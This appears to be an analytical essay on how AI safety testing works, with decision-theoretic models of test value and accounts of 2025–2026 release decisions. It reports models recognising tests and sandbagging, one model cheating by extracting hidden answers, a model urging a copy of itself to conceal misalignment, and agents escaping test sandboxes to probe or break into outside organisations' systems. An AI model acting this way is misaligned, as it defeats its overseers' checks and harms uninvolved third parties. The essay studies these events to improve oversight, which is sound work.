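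Testers may also mistake a model's refusal to do a task for an inability to do it. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues reviewed developers' safety reports in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) and found that companies rarely tested a model both with and without its safeguards. Meta described some models as running "without guardrails", but they still refused requests. Outside testers mostly had access only to the safeguarded versions. Access has since improved in some cases. For its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received a "railfree" version as well as the final one, and could read the model's unedited reasoning.

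### Recognising the test and cheating on it

Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% over an experimental OpenAI training run. Suppose that the same shares of dangerous models recognised the test in the running example and passed it, while the test still flagged 60% of the others. The test's sensitivity would fall from 59% to 48%. After a clean result, the estimated chance that a model is dangerous would be 6.1%, compared with 4.8% at the lower rate of awareness.

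The true effect could be smaller, because a model that recognises a test may still misbehave in it, or larger, because a model may recognise a test without showing it. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to identify some tasks as tests and to behave differently in them, and that researchers have observed sandbagging (underperforming on purpose) in experiments. A regulator cannot tell from this evidence how often a dangerous model would sandbag in a real pre-release test.

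Cheating can distort a score in either direction. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about tests it wasn't supposed to see. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested in the same harness, though it thinks prompts and task wording can affect the rate.

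METR's usual rule counts cheating as failure, and it gave an estimate of 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol (95% confidence interval 5 to 40). This may understate what the model can do, because it might have been able to solve the same tasks without cheating. Counting cheating as success gave an estimate of over 270 hours, which may overstate the model's ability. Leaving out the attempts with cheating gave 71 hours, but it also left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

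METR had earlier considered 20 hours too short for catastrophic risks. A result of 11.3 hours therefore seems reassuring, but 71 or 270 hours would not settle whether the model poses such risks. METR concluded from other evidence that the model could not fully automate AI research.

METR was reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported the model's bad behaviour, because this suggested that OpenAI would also have noticed something worse. METR could become more worried if future models appeared to misbehave much less often, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Some incidents OpenAI reported support this worry, including attempts by the model to tell another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR doesn't think an ordinary pre-release test can determine whether a fall in recorded incidents means that models have improved or that they have become better at hiding,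 because testers would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

### What happened in a real laboratory

Benchmarks can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In biology, leading models do better than experts on written tests of laboratory troubleshooting and protocols. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this ability helps beginners do physical laboratory work. The trial resembles the ideal test that Righetti, one of its senior authors, proposed in 2024.

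From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked separately on the main steps for building a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had 39 sessions of four hours each. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Participants received goals but no protocols and had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

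Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the internet group. A larger share of the AI group also reached each of 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the trial. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have helped modestly or not at all.

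In the participants' chat logs, models could give step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often supplied wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the cloning task, which may explain why strong benchmark scores did not lead to finished viruses. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Neither earlier experience with AI nor heavier use during the trial clearly predicted success at growing cells, the only task with enough successes for such a comparison. The trial didn't test trained biologists or teams, so a reassuring result for novices doesn't rule out threats from them.

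Hong and colleagues published the results on 18 February 2026, almost six months after the last session. By then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI had released GPT-5.2, so the results were already about an earlier generation of models.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, expect such delays to continue, since large human trials take months and models improve from week to week. They propose using past trials to work out how a model's benchmark scores relate to how much it helps people, and then using each new model's scores to predict how much it would help. Researchers would run new trials only as spot checks or when the prediction was worrying. This would be much faster, but it needs a stock of good trials, and Vaccaro and colleagues find that most existing ones had too few participants or no proper control group. Benchmarks on which every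 model gets full marks would also be useless for the prediction.

They also want researchers to check that performance on a proxy task predicts performance on similar tasks before relying on it. As an example of an adequate standard, they suggest that the proxy should explain more than a quarter of the variation in results, which could still leave nearly three quarters unexplained.

Bengio and colleagues call the difference between test results and behaviour in use the "evaluation gap". In the biology trial, the benchmarks suggested more danger than the laboratory results did. Bengio and colleagues cite a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions that found the opposite, in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers. A regulator therefore can't correct for the gap by adding the same safety margin to every score.

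### Tests that models have outgrown

A model's failure on a test is most reassuring when the test is easy, and the leading models now fail fewer easy tests. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, written around the start of 2025, describes how developers had implicitly relied on low scores to justify releasing models. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that are hard to answer with a search engine, came out in 2023, and models reached human level on it within a year. LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark, came out in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview had scored 75% on its questions about correcting laboratory instructions, close to the 79% that human experts scored with internet access.

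The biology trial suggests that a model could pass these tests without being dangerous. But once models passed, developers could no longer use their simplest argument for release. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. Those developers then had to show that the safeguards worked, which requires a different kind of evidence. In early 2025 Lawrence Chan, then at METR, told Transformer that the field was "not at all" ready to provide it.

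Some cybersecurity tests have also become too easy to measure the full ability of the strongest models. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly 100% of the time on the longest tasks in AISI's suite of narrow hacking exercises, even with a budget limited to 2.5 million tokens. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* quotes AISI as saying that without this limit "success rates are so high that time horizons become impossible to calculate". The limit keeps scores comparable across models and leaves some failures to measure, but it also makes the models look weaker than they are. Longer tasks would solve this but have their own drawbacks.

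Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, received a request for a "hard mode" version of a popular benchmark, in which models would have to exploit serious unpublished software flaws. He told Axios that to do this responsibly he would have to buy such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million, and each would lose much of its value as a test once it became public.

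### Time, access and money

Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) appeared the week after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a safety test. Some testers told Axios they now get days with a new model before its release, down from weeks. They often share a single connection with other testers, and the developer limits how much anyone can use it.

These limits matter more as tests need more tokens. Running AISI's 71 short hacking exercises five times each, with 50 million tokens per run, could take up to 17.75 billion tokens. If a developer allowed a million tokens a minute, that would take more than 12 days, though runs that succeed early would shorten it. Cost is less of an obstacle for this suite, since AISI paid about $10 per run on average in its March experiments, which would come to roughly $3,500 for the whole set. Testers with a few days and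 a restricted connection might have to reduce the token budget per run or the number of runs, and a smaller budget per run can produce the underestimates that AISI warns about.

Chan attributes much of this to companies giving access voluntarily. "As a result," he told Axios, "you have to stay on their good side." For its work on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR says that the review was meant only to catch confidential information and that it changed none of its conclusions as a result. It also says that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

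### Where sensitivity can be estimated

To measure a test's sensitivity, researchers need a definition of a dangerous model and some way other than the test to tell which models meet it. They can partly do this for cyberattacks, because a computer can check whether an attack worked. They can treat the results of a test with a large token budget as the truth and see which models a test with a smaller budget misses. No model that AISI tested completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. If testers had allowed 20 million and flagged only models that completed all of it, they would have missed every model now known to be able to do so. This estimates sensitivity only relative to AISI's test, since a larger budget might reveal more models that can complete it.

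Suppose that researchers run a randomised trial of AI help with biology as large as Hong and colleagues'. Suppose also that the true completion rate with the internet alone is 6.6%, and that the researchers flag the models if the AI group does significantly better at the usual 5% level. They would have only about a 30% chance of flagging models that double the completion rate. The chance rises to about 70% for models that triple it and about 99% for models that multiply it by five.

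After such a clean result, a regulator who started from the running example's 10% should therefore lower that estimate only to about 7.5% if they think a doubling is dangerous, but can lower it to well below 1% if they worry only about a fivefold increase. Vaccaro and colleagues want at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters, giving a fivefold increase as an example. The trial meets that standard for a fivefold increase, but a doubling could still matter if many people were trying to build a weapon. All these figures apply to novices using mid-2025 models.

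The ordinary reliability of a released product is easier to estimate. Testers can draw a random sample of real conversations and count the unsafe answers. This method works as long as future users resemble past ones and someone can recognise an unsafe answer. It does not help with harms that are too rare or too severe to wait for examples.

No comparable estimate exists for models that hide their aims or abilities, because researchers have no set of models known to do this without being deliberately trained to. Researchers can train models to underperform on purpose and measure how often testers notice, but the result would describe those models, which might hide their abilities less skilfully than a model that learned to do so by itself.

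## When a test is worth its cost

A regulator who knew a test's sensitivity exactly would still have to decide whether to run it. The gain from running it is the test's value of information, which is how much the expected outcome improves when the regulator can base the release decision on the result. Calculating it takes two more numbers: *B*, the benefit of releasing a safe model, and *L*, the loss from releasing a dangerous one. Holding a model back counts as zero.

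If a model is dangerous with probability *p*, releasing it is worth (1 − *p*)*B* − *pL* on average, where *B* is the benefit of releasing a safe model and *L* is the loss from releasing a dangerous one. This is positive when *p* is below the release threshold, *B*/(*B* + *L*). If *B* is set to 1, one dangerous release would cancel the benefit of *L* safe ones.

Suppose *L* is 5, so the threshold is one in six, or 16.7%. The model in the running example has a 10% chance of being dangerous, which is below the threshold, so without a test the regulator should release it, for an expected value of 0.9 − 0.5, or 0.40. With the test, a flag raises the probability of danger to 40%, well above the threshold, and the regulator holds the model back. Out of 100 such models, the test stops six dangerous ones, which saves 0.30 per model tested, and nine safe ones, which loses 0.09. The expected value rises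 from 0.40 to 0.61, so the test is worth 0.21. A perfect test would be worth 0.50, which is the most the regulator should spend on any test.

The same test can be worth much more or nothing, depending on *L*. Its result can change the best decision only when *L* is between 1.5 and about 20. Below that range, the threshold is above 40%, and the regulator should release the model even if the test flags it. Above that range, the threshold is below 4.7%, and the regulator should hold the model back even after a clean result. The test's value peaks at 0.45 when *L* is 9, because the threshold then equals the 10% prior and a regulator without a test would have no reason to prefer either choice.

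Nobody knows *B* or *L* precisely for a real model, but we can estimate roughly when the test is useful. The extreme risks that Shevlane and colleagues wrote about start at hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If releasing a safe model were worth $10 billion to society, a loss of $200 billion would make *L* equal to 20, almost the point at which a clean result from this test stops being useful.

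### High stakes and the default

At *L* = 30, the threshold for release is 3.2%. A regulator who already holds back untested models gains nothing from the test, because even a model that passes has a 4.7% chance of being dangerous. But if developers would otherwise release their models untested, each release has an expected value of −2.10. Stopping the flagged models raises this to −0.39, an improvement of 1.71. Holding back every model would be better still, but a government that cannot or will not do that is better off with the test than without it.

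The gap between the two defaults widens as the stakes rise. At *L* = 1,000, acting on flags saves about 60 per model if the default is release. If the default is to hold models back, a clean result could justify release only if the test flagged more than 99.2% of dangerous models, assuming the same false alarm rate. So Manheim can be right that a mediocre test is far better than none, and Barnett and Thiergart can also be right that passing it should entitle a developer to very little, even about the same test and the same catastrophe.

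Tests that are worth nothing separately may be worth something together. At *L* = 30, a regulator who holds models back by default gains nothing from either test alone. But if the tests err independently, two clean results lower the probability that a model is dangerous to 2.1%, which is below the threshold, and releasing a model only after both results are clean is worth 0.25. If both tests miss exactly the same dangerous models, the pair is worth nothing too.

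The stakes also determine which kind of test to choose. The next table gives the value of the running example's test and of the easy and hard tests, relative to the best decision a regulator could make without a test.

| Test | *L* = 1 | *L* = 5 | *L* = 9 | *L* = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 0 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Easy | 0 | 0.03 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Hard | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0 |

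At *L* = 30, where the possible loss is greatest, only the easy test has any value, although the hardest, most realistic test may seem the natural choice. The easy test holds back half of all safe models, but its clean results lower the danger to 1.1%. This depends on its 95% sensitivity, which critics of easy tests doubt.

### The same choice in medicine

Doctors also have to decide whether to treat, test first or do neither. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer took the benefits and harms of a treatment as given and worked out how likely a disease must be before a test is worthwhile. If the probability of disease is below a "testing" threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat, because even a positive result would not justify treatment. If it is above a higher "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor should treat without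 testing, because even a negative result would not justify withholding treatment.

Treating a patient corresponds to holding back a model, since both precautions do harm if they are unnecessary. In the running example with *L* = 5, the two thresholds are 3.2% and 31%. Someone who thinks the model has a 1% chance of being dangerous should release it untested, and someone who thinks the chance is 50% should hold it back untested. Although they disagree about the risk, both should agree that the test is a waste of money. The test is worth paying for only if the estimate falls between the thresholds, as 10% does.

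Both thresholds fall as the disease becomes more threatening. In *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023) estimated them for hospital patients with HIV who might have tuberculosis. For stable patients, a rapid genetic test was worth running when the probability of disease was between 8.2% and 97%. For unstable patients, the range was 0.08% to 23%, and above it doctors should start treatment without waiting for a test. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* describes a patient so likely to have the disease that even a negative result would leave the probability above the treatment threshold. The regulator at *L* = 30 is in the same position after a clean result.

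Doctors' instincts do not match these calculations. De Rooij and colleagues found that the calculated threshold for treating one form of tuberculosis was around 2–3%, while most doctors said they would not treat below 20–50%. One possible explanation is that causing harm by treating a patient bothers doctors more than allowing harm by not treating. An official could make a similar error in either direction, depending on whether blocking a model or approving it felt more like causing harm. Writing down *B* and *L* before seeing the result would at least let others criticize the error. Gekker and colleagues would also settle in advance whether to act on the result alone or have experts weigh it with other evidence.

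The numbers need consistent definitions as well. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, warn against counting the same uncertainty twice, which happens when doctors define a disease by the outcome they want to prevent. Suppose that 10% of models have a dangerous ability, and that one in ten of those would lead to a disaster with a loss of 50. The expected loss from releasing a model with the ability is then 5, and the expected loss from releasing an untested model is 10% of that, or 0.5. A regulator who multiplied the 5 by the 1% chance of disaster would count the one-in-ten chance twice and get 0.05.

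### Why free information should not hurt

None of the values in the table is negative, because free information never lowers the expected value for a decision-maker who interprets it correctly and may ignore it. The British statistician I. J. Good proved this in 1967. Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in an unpublished manuscript in the 1920s, as Skyrms recounts in *The Value of Knowledge*.

The proof compares deciding before the test result with deciding after it. At *L* = 5, the regulator has an 85% chance of a clean result, after which release is worth 0.72, and a 15% chance of a flag, after which release is worth −1.40. A regulator who releases the model without waiting for the result gets the average of the two, 0.40. A regulator who waits can release after a clean result and withhold release, which is worth zero, after a flag, for an average of 0.61. Choosing the best act after each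 result is never worse on average than choosing one act in advance, and it is better if the best act depends on the result.

In the early 1950s, the American statistician David Blackwell showed that one test is at least as good as another for every possible decision-maker exactly when someone could reproduce the weaker test by adding random errors to the stronger test's results. Any test meets this standard when compared with no test. None of the three tests in the table meets it when compared with another, which is why each is the best for some value of *L*.

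Testers are often unsure what they saw, for instance whether a model solved a task or cheated. Good's result can still hold despite this uncertainty. Graves extended it to people who learn something only with some probability (*The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*). But Bradley and Steele found that it does not extend to people with imprecise beliefs, such as a regulator who can give only a range for the test's sensitivity (*Can free evidence be bad?*).

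*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the theorem's general conclusion "clearly false" and looks for the error in the proof's assumptions. Skyrms defends the theorem but states its conditions. The decision-maker must update correctly on the result and then choose the best act, and must know in advance that they will do both. The experiment must be free, and performing it must not change anything that matters to the decision. Real AI tests can violate all of these conditions.

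A regulator who misreads test results can do worse than one who never tests. At *L* = 30, a regulator who would hold back untested models but released every model with a clean result would lose 0.39 per model compared with never testing. A regulator can also read flags too strictly. At *L* = 1, holding back every flagged model would lose 0.03 each time, and Gekker and colleagues add that testers whose tests are too strict may lose the trust they need when a real danger appears.

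Good's theorem also concerns one person deciding alone, whereas developers, legislators and the models themselves can react to a test. If developers took less care because they expected the test to catch their mistakes, and the share of dangerous models rose from 10% to a little over 17%, the whole gain at *L* = 5 would disappear. If they instead took more care to avoid a flag, and the share fell to 5%, the expected value would rise from 0.61 to about 0.76. Alfour and his critics disagree largely about which of these happens, which can't be determined from the theorem.

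### Money and delay

A test is worth running only if its value of information is higher than its cost. If the test in the running example cost 0.10, it would be worth running only for *L* between about 3.2 and 17.8, instead of between 1.5 and about 20. De Rooij and colleagues likewise point out that an expensive or invasive medical test may not be worth doing even when the probability of disease lies between the two thresholds.

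The price of a test rarely makes it a bad bargain for society. METR (2026) estimates that it used about $400,000 of computing credits to investigate how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face. If a safe release is worth $10 billion, the running example's test is worth $2.1 billion at *L* = 5, so even a very expensive evaluation would be worth the money. But society usually doesn't pay for the tests it benefits from. An evaluation company that buys unpublished software flaws for a test receives none of the benefit of the losses it prevents, so it may reasonably decide not to build the test.

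Delay could matter more. Suppose a model is useful for one year before a better one replaces it, with the benefit spread evenly over the year. At *L* = 5, a test would have to delay release by about three months before the lost benefit cancelled the test's value. Outside testers get a few days or weeks, far less than that. A regulator using these figures would give them more time.

### Tests that harm outsiders

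Skyrms uses an Abbott and Costello film to illustrate one way Good's theorem can fail. Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment, but he uses it up by lighting it to check that it is dry. Several AI tests in 2026 had a worse effect, because the models being tested reached the systems of organisations that had nothing to do with the tests.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed the best-known case, the break-in at Hugging Face, on 21 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on earlier signs that its models were escaping their test environments.

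The disclosure led Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations, as early as April. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the contractor that supplied the test environment. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that in one exercise its engineers had invented a company name that turned out to match a real web domain. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. A Meta model was involved in a separate but broadly similar incident, according to Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026).

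Government testers also had an incident in late July, when UK AISI tested agents that included Anthropic's Mythos 5 and deliberately gave them internet access. AISI's technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026), reports 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts at two exercises. The agents' attempts failed, and AISI knows of no harm. It partly blames its own test design. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports three more incidents in October, in which agents in another organisation's alignment evaluation probed Epoch's site and impersonated staff but got no private data.

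Anthropic's six runs amount to about one in 23,500, a far lower rate than AISI's. But most of Anthropic's runs may have offered the model no way out, so the two rates are weak evidence of which models are more dangerous. Both rates also exclude any undiscovered cases, and a researcher at the security company SentinelOne told reporters that there may be victims nobody knows about.

A model that attacks strangers during a test would not necessarily have attacked them after release, because testers often switch safeguards off. Anthropic says that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what happened in its three incidents. If that is right, the tests exposed outsiders to a danger that ordinary release would not have created.

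The value of information limits how much of this danger is acceptable. At *L* = 5, the running example's test is worth 0.21. If an escape during the test did as much harm as releasing a dangerous model, the test would be worth running only if the chance of an escape was below 4.2%. If an escape did a tenth as much harm, which seems closer to the incidents so far, the chance could be as high as 42%. On these figures, a society that weighs everybody's losses could accept a fairly high risk of minor incidents. But the owners of the affected systems never agreed to that risk, and a developer who ignores their losses will take too little care. Lawsuits may partly correct this. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI, and that its attorney general called the Hugging Face incident one of 80 that showed a "loss of control".

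### Sealing the test off

Testers can cut off internet access, but this makes the test less realistic. Before the incidents, Gekker and colleagues pointed out that real attackers are usually online, so a test without a connection may no longer represent the threat. Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive and one of Gekker's co-authors, now suggests that some models may need controlled access to realistic online environments. The trade-off is real, although Irregular has an interest in selling such tests and its own misconfigured environments were part of the problem.

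If sealing off the running example's test lowered its sensitivity from 60% to 40% without changing its false alarm rate, its value at *L* = 5 would fall from 0.21 to 0.11. The regulator should seal it off if the connection adds more than 0.10 in expected harm to outsiders. Sealing off a test of laboratory knowledge may not lower its value at all, because the model needs no live target.

Axios reports that when EquiStamp's Chris Canal worried about the price of unpublished software flaws, an AI company told him that its model could use the open internet to find new ones. Such an extremely realistic test would save the testers money but shift the risk to the software's owners.

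Closer supervision may be better than either full access or none. OpenAI plans to monitor its most capable unreleased models more closely and aims to alert its safety staff to worrying behaviour within 30 minutes. Anthropic thinks its incidents would have been less likely if it had checked every route to the internet beforehand and watched the runs live. It also thinks that a prompt stating which systems were off limits would probably have kept its models off the internet. These precautions are a small burden compared with making a test much less sensitive, though Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, warns that it is hard to build a secure box for something "much smarter than you".

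### Pauses in testing

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day its review found the first suspicious runs. Reuters reported on 31 August that outside testing of unreleased models had stopped for several weeks before resuming with new safeguards, while internal testing had stopped only briefly. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic also halted some of its riskier training for several weeks. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks (Nolan, 2026).

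Pausing testing causes little loss if the developer also holds back the models it would have tested. If it releases them untested, the loss in the running example is 0.21 per model when *L* is 5 and 1.71 when *L* is 30. A regulator who orders testers to stop after an incident should therefore decide at the same time what happens to the models waiting to be tested.

The incidents also provided information that the planned tests had not. In a later assessment, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added a deliberately misconfigured exercise that cannot be solved within the rules, to see whether a model will go out of bounds. This may help Anthropic's tests detect such behaviour, although outsiders bore much of the harm from the incidents that showed the exercise was needed.

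Stopping tests would not have removed the danger of escape, because models also act during training. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) describes an internal OpenAI model that escaped a restricted training environment on 20 September, with no evaluation involved. Some evaluators now want outside testing to begin during training. This would warn developers earlier, but testers would be handling models that are even less understood, and would need better containment than the tests of 2026 had.

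## Whether results change decisions or create false confidence

In March 2026, Alfour wrote that he knew of no outside evaluation that had blocked or delayed a model. By then, Anthropic and OpenAI had each added safeguards to a model because their tests could not rule out danger. By the end of September, they had made three more decisions to restrict a model. In all five cases, the developer made the decision and based its published reasons mainly on its own tests.

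| Model | What the tests found | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Anthropic could not rule out serious help with weapons of mass destruction | Released it with stricter safeguards |
| ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | OpenAI could not rule out serious help with biological weapons | Rated it "High" risk and released it with extra safeguards |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Strong hacking abilities | Kept it from general release |
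| GPT-6 Astra (August 2026) | OpenAI could not rule out "Critical" hacking abilities | Tightened internal controls, then restricted access to those abilities |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (September 2026) | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits | Shelved the planned public release |

### From an uncertain result to a safeguard

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets levels of ability at which a model needs stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3 or ASL-3. *Activating ASL3 protections*, which explains the Opus 4 decision in detail, says the policy also requires these protections for any model that Anthropic has not yet found to be sufficiently far below such a level. Anthropic had not settled this for Opus 4, so an inconclusive result had the same consequence as a flag. The company had to establish that a dangerous ability was absent before it could use the weaker protections,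 whereas Alfour complains that evaluators leave the public to prove danger. However, Anthropic also judged its own evidence.

The stricter protections target chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Classifiers, which are separate AI systems, monitor users' questions and Opus 4's answers and block a narrow class of weapons information. Anthropic also pays outsiders who find ways around the classifiers, and it can generate similar attacks to train a better classifier. More than 100 security controls protect the model's weights from theft. One limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, which makes the weights slow to steal because they are a very large file. Anthropic acknowledges that the safeguards don't cover other kinds of danger and sometimes block legitimate questions.

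The best evidence in the five cases that test results affected what a developer did is that Opus 4 got these safeguards and Claude Sonnet 4 did not. Anthropic described both models in the same safety report but released Sonnet 4 under the older ASL-2 standard. It had also decided that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need the safeguards. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that Anthropic prepared them in anticipation of models that might need them. But if Opus 4 had got them only because they were ready, Sonnet 4 could have had them too. The extra computing power that the classifiers use may explain part of the difference.

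*Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, repeats TIME's report that evaluators found Opus 4 might help novices build biological weapons. Anthropic itself said only that it had not yet determined whether the model needed the protections.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. OpenAI rated the system "High" as a precaution, without proof that it could give a novice serious help.

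Developers went further in 2026, starting when Anthropic decided to withhold Mythos Preview. In August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical" for cyberattacks, the level above "High" in its safety framework. It paused internal work that did not meet stronger controls. It released the model in September but, Axios reported, limited the full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Later that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

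The finding about GPT-6.1 Astra concerned propensity, while the other four concerned capability. This may help explain why OpenAI shelved the release. A classifier that blocks dangerous requests does little to stop a model from exceeding its instructions when nobody has asked for anything dangerous.

### What outside tests added

These cases are consistent with Alfour's claim about outside evaluations. An outside test can change a release decision if it reveals something that the developer's tests missed. Testers who get only a few days with a model will rarely find anything new, and they cannot make a developer act on what it already knows.

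AISI's test of Mythos Preview also gave people who suspected Anthropic of exaggerating the danger a reason to take it seriously, because AISI is a government body with nothing to sell.

The public also sees only part of what happens. Outside testers sign confidentiality agreements, so a tester could have persuaded a developer to delay a model without either of them announcing it. Developers choose which decisions to explain, and they have good reason to publicise the ones that make them look careful. The five cases therefore show that test results can lead to precautions, but not how often they do.

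### Releases that went ahead

Developers have also released models after worrying results, as OpenAI did with o1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Leicht fears that such releases teach people to ignore warnings. But releasing a model after a bad result doesn't prove that the developer ignored it. Anthropic released Opus 4 with an unresolved danger and responded with safeguards. OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol targeted misuse, whereas METR was worried about the model's own cheating. Still, METR did not think the model was far ahead of others, so the release may have been reasonable. To show that OpenAI ignored the result, a critic would need to know which precautions the result warranted and whether OpenAI took them.

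A developer can also change its own rules about how to respond. The May 2025 Effective Altruism Forum post notes that the United States had no binding rules for the most advanced models, so policies like Anthropic's were voluntary. It describes their central promise as not releasing a model that tests had shown to be too risky until the company had adequate safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked such safeguards.

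Two months later it withheld Mythos Preview anyway, so the company did not need the pledge in order to act on a result. A pledge matters most when acting on a result would require a large sacrifice, such as stopping for many months while competitors continue. None of the five decisions required a sacrifice that large. Anthropic described the extra computing for Opus 4's classifiers as moderate, and OpenAI could still sell GPT-6 Astra after it shelved the successor. We can therefore infer little from these cases about what either company would do if a test result threatened its position in the market.

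### When a clean result removes a safeguard

Anthropic planned to keep testing Opus 4 after its release. If Anthropic concluded that the model was below the threshold for ASL-3 protections, it might remove or adjust them. A test result that suggests low risk can therefore lead a developer to take fewer precautions, which is sensible only if the result is strong enough evidence that the risk is low.

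The running example can show how strong it has to be. Suppose *L*, the loss from releasing a dangerous model, is 5, and the developer can add a safeguard that halves this loss but lowers the value of each release by 0.1. With no test, release is worth 0.40 without the safeguard and 0.55 with it (0.9 − 0.25 − 0.1). The next table adds a test that flags 10% of safe models and either 60% or 20% of dangerous ones.

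| Policy | 60% sensitivity | 20% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| No test, release with the safeguard | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Hold back after a flag, drop the safeguard after a clean result | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Hold back after a flag, keep the safeguard after a clean result | 0.625 | 0.52 |

With the better test, a developer who drops the safeguard after a clean result still does slightly better than one who never tests and always keeps it. With the weaker test, the same developer does 0.14 worse per model than one who never tests. The weaker test then does harm, even though its results are accurate within their limits, because the developer gives up a useful precaution on weak evidence.

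The safeguard costs 0.1 and prevents a loss of 2.5 if the model is dangerous, so it is worth using when the chance of danger is above 4%. After a clean result on the better test, that chance is 4.7%, so dropping the safeguard is a small mistake, with an expected net loss of 0.015. After a clean result on the weaker test, the chance is still 9.0%, and dropping the safeguard is a large mistake. After a clean result on the easy test from the earlier tables, the chance is only 1.1%, so a developer would be right to drop the safeguard.

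If a developer always drops the safeguard after a clean result, testing is better than guarding every release without a test only if the test catches more than 48% of dangerous models. The test in the running example catches 60%, but evaluation awareness at the highest rate that Apollo Research and OpenAI measured could lower that to just under 48%.

A developer might not notice if sensitivity fell from 60% to 20%, because the share of models with a clean result would rise only from 85% to 89%. To tell these rates apart, someone would have to test a great many models and know how many of them were dangerous. A developer who believed sensitivity was 60% when it was 20% would expect 0.61 per model and get 0.41.

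A safeguard with little downside also makes testing less valuable. The better test was worth 0.21 when the only choices were to release the model or hold it back. With the safeguard available, it adds only 0.075 to the 0.55 that the developer could have without testing. The weaker test adds nothing, because even a flag from it raises the chance of danger only to 18%, and releasing with the safeguard is worthwhile up to about 26%. A developer with only the weaker test should therefore release every model with the safeguard, whatever the result.

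Some tests are more useful for choosing safeguards than for deciding whether to release a model. If the developer released every model but guarded only those the easy test flagged, the value would be 0.58. Anthropic did something similar when it applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 and the ordinary standard to Sonnet 4.

### What missed diagnoses do to patients

Medical researchers have studied for decades whether people relax too much after a clean result. In *False-negative results in screening programmes*, Petticrew, Sowden and colleagues (2000) reviewed what happens when a screening test misses a disease. They went through 6,660 abstracts and found only 13 papers with figures on the medical consequences. Most of the evidence was weak. They concluded that missed cases might delay the detection of breast and cervical cancer, but that there was little evidence on the psychological effects.

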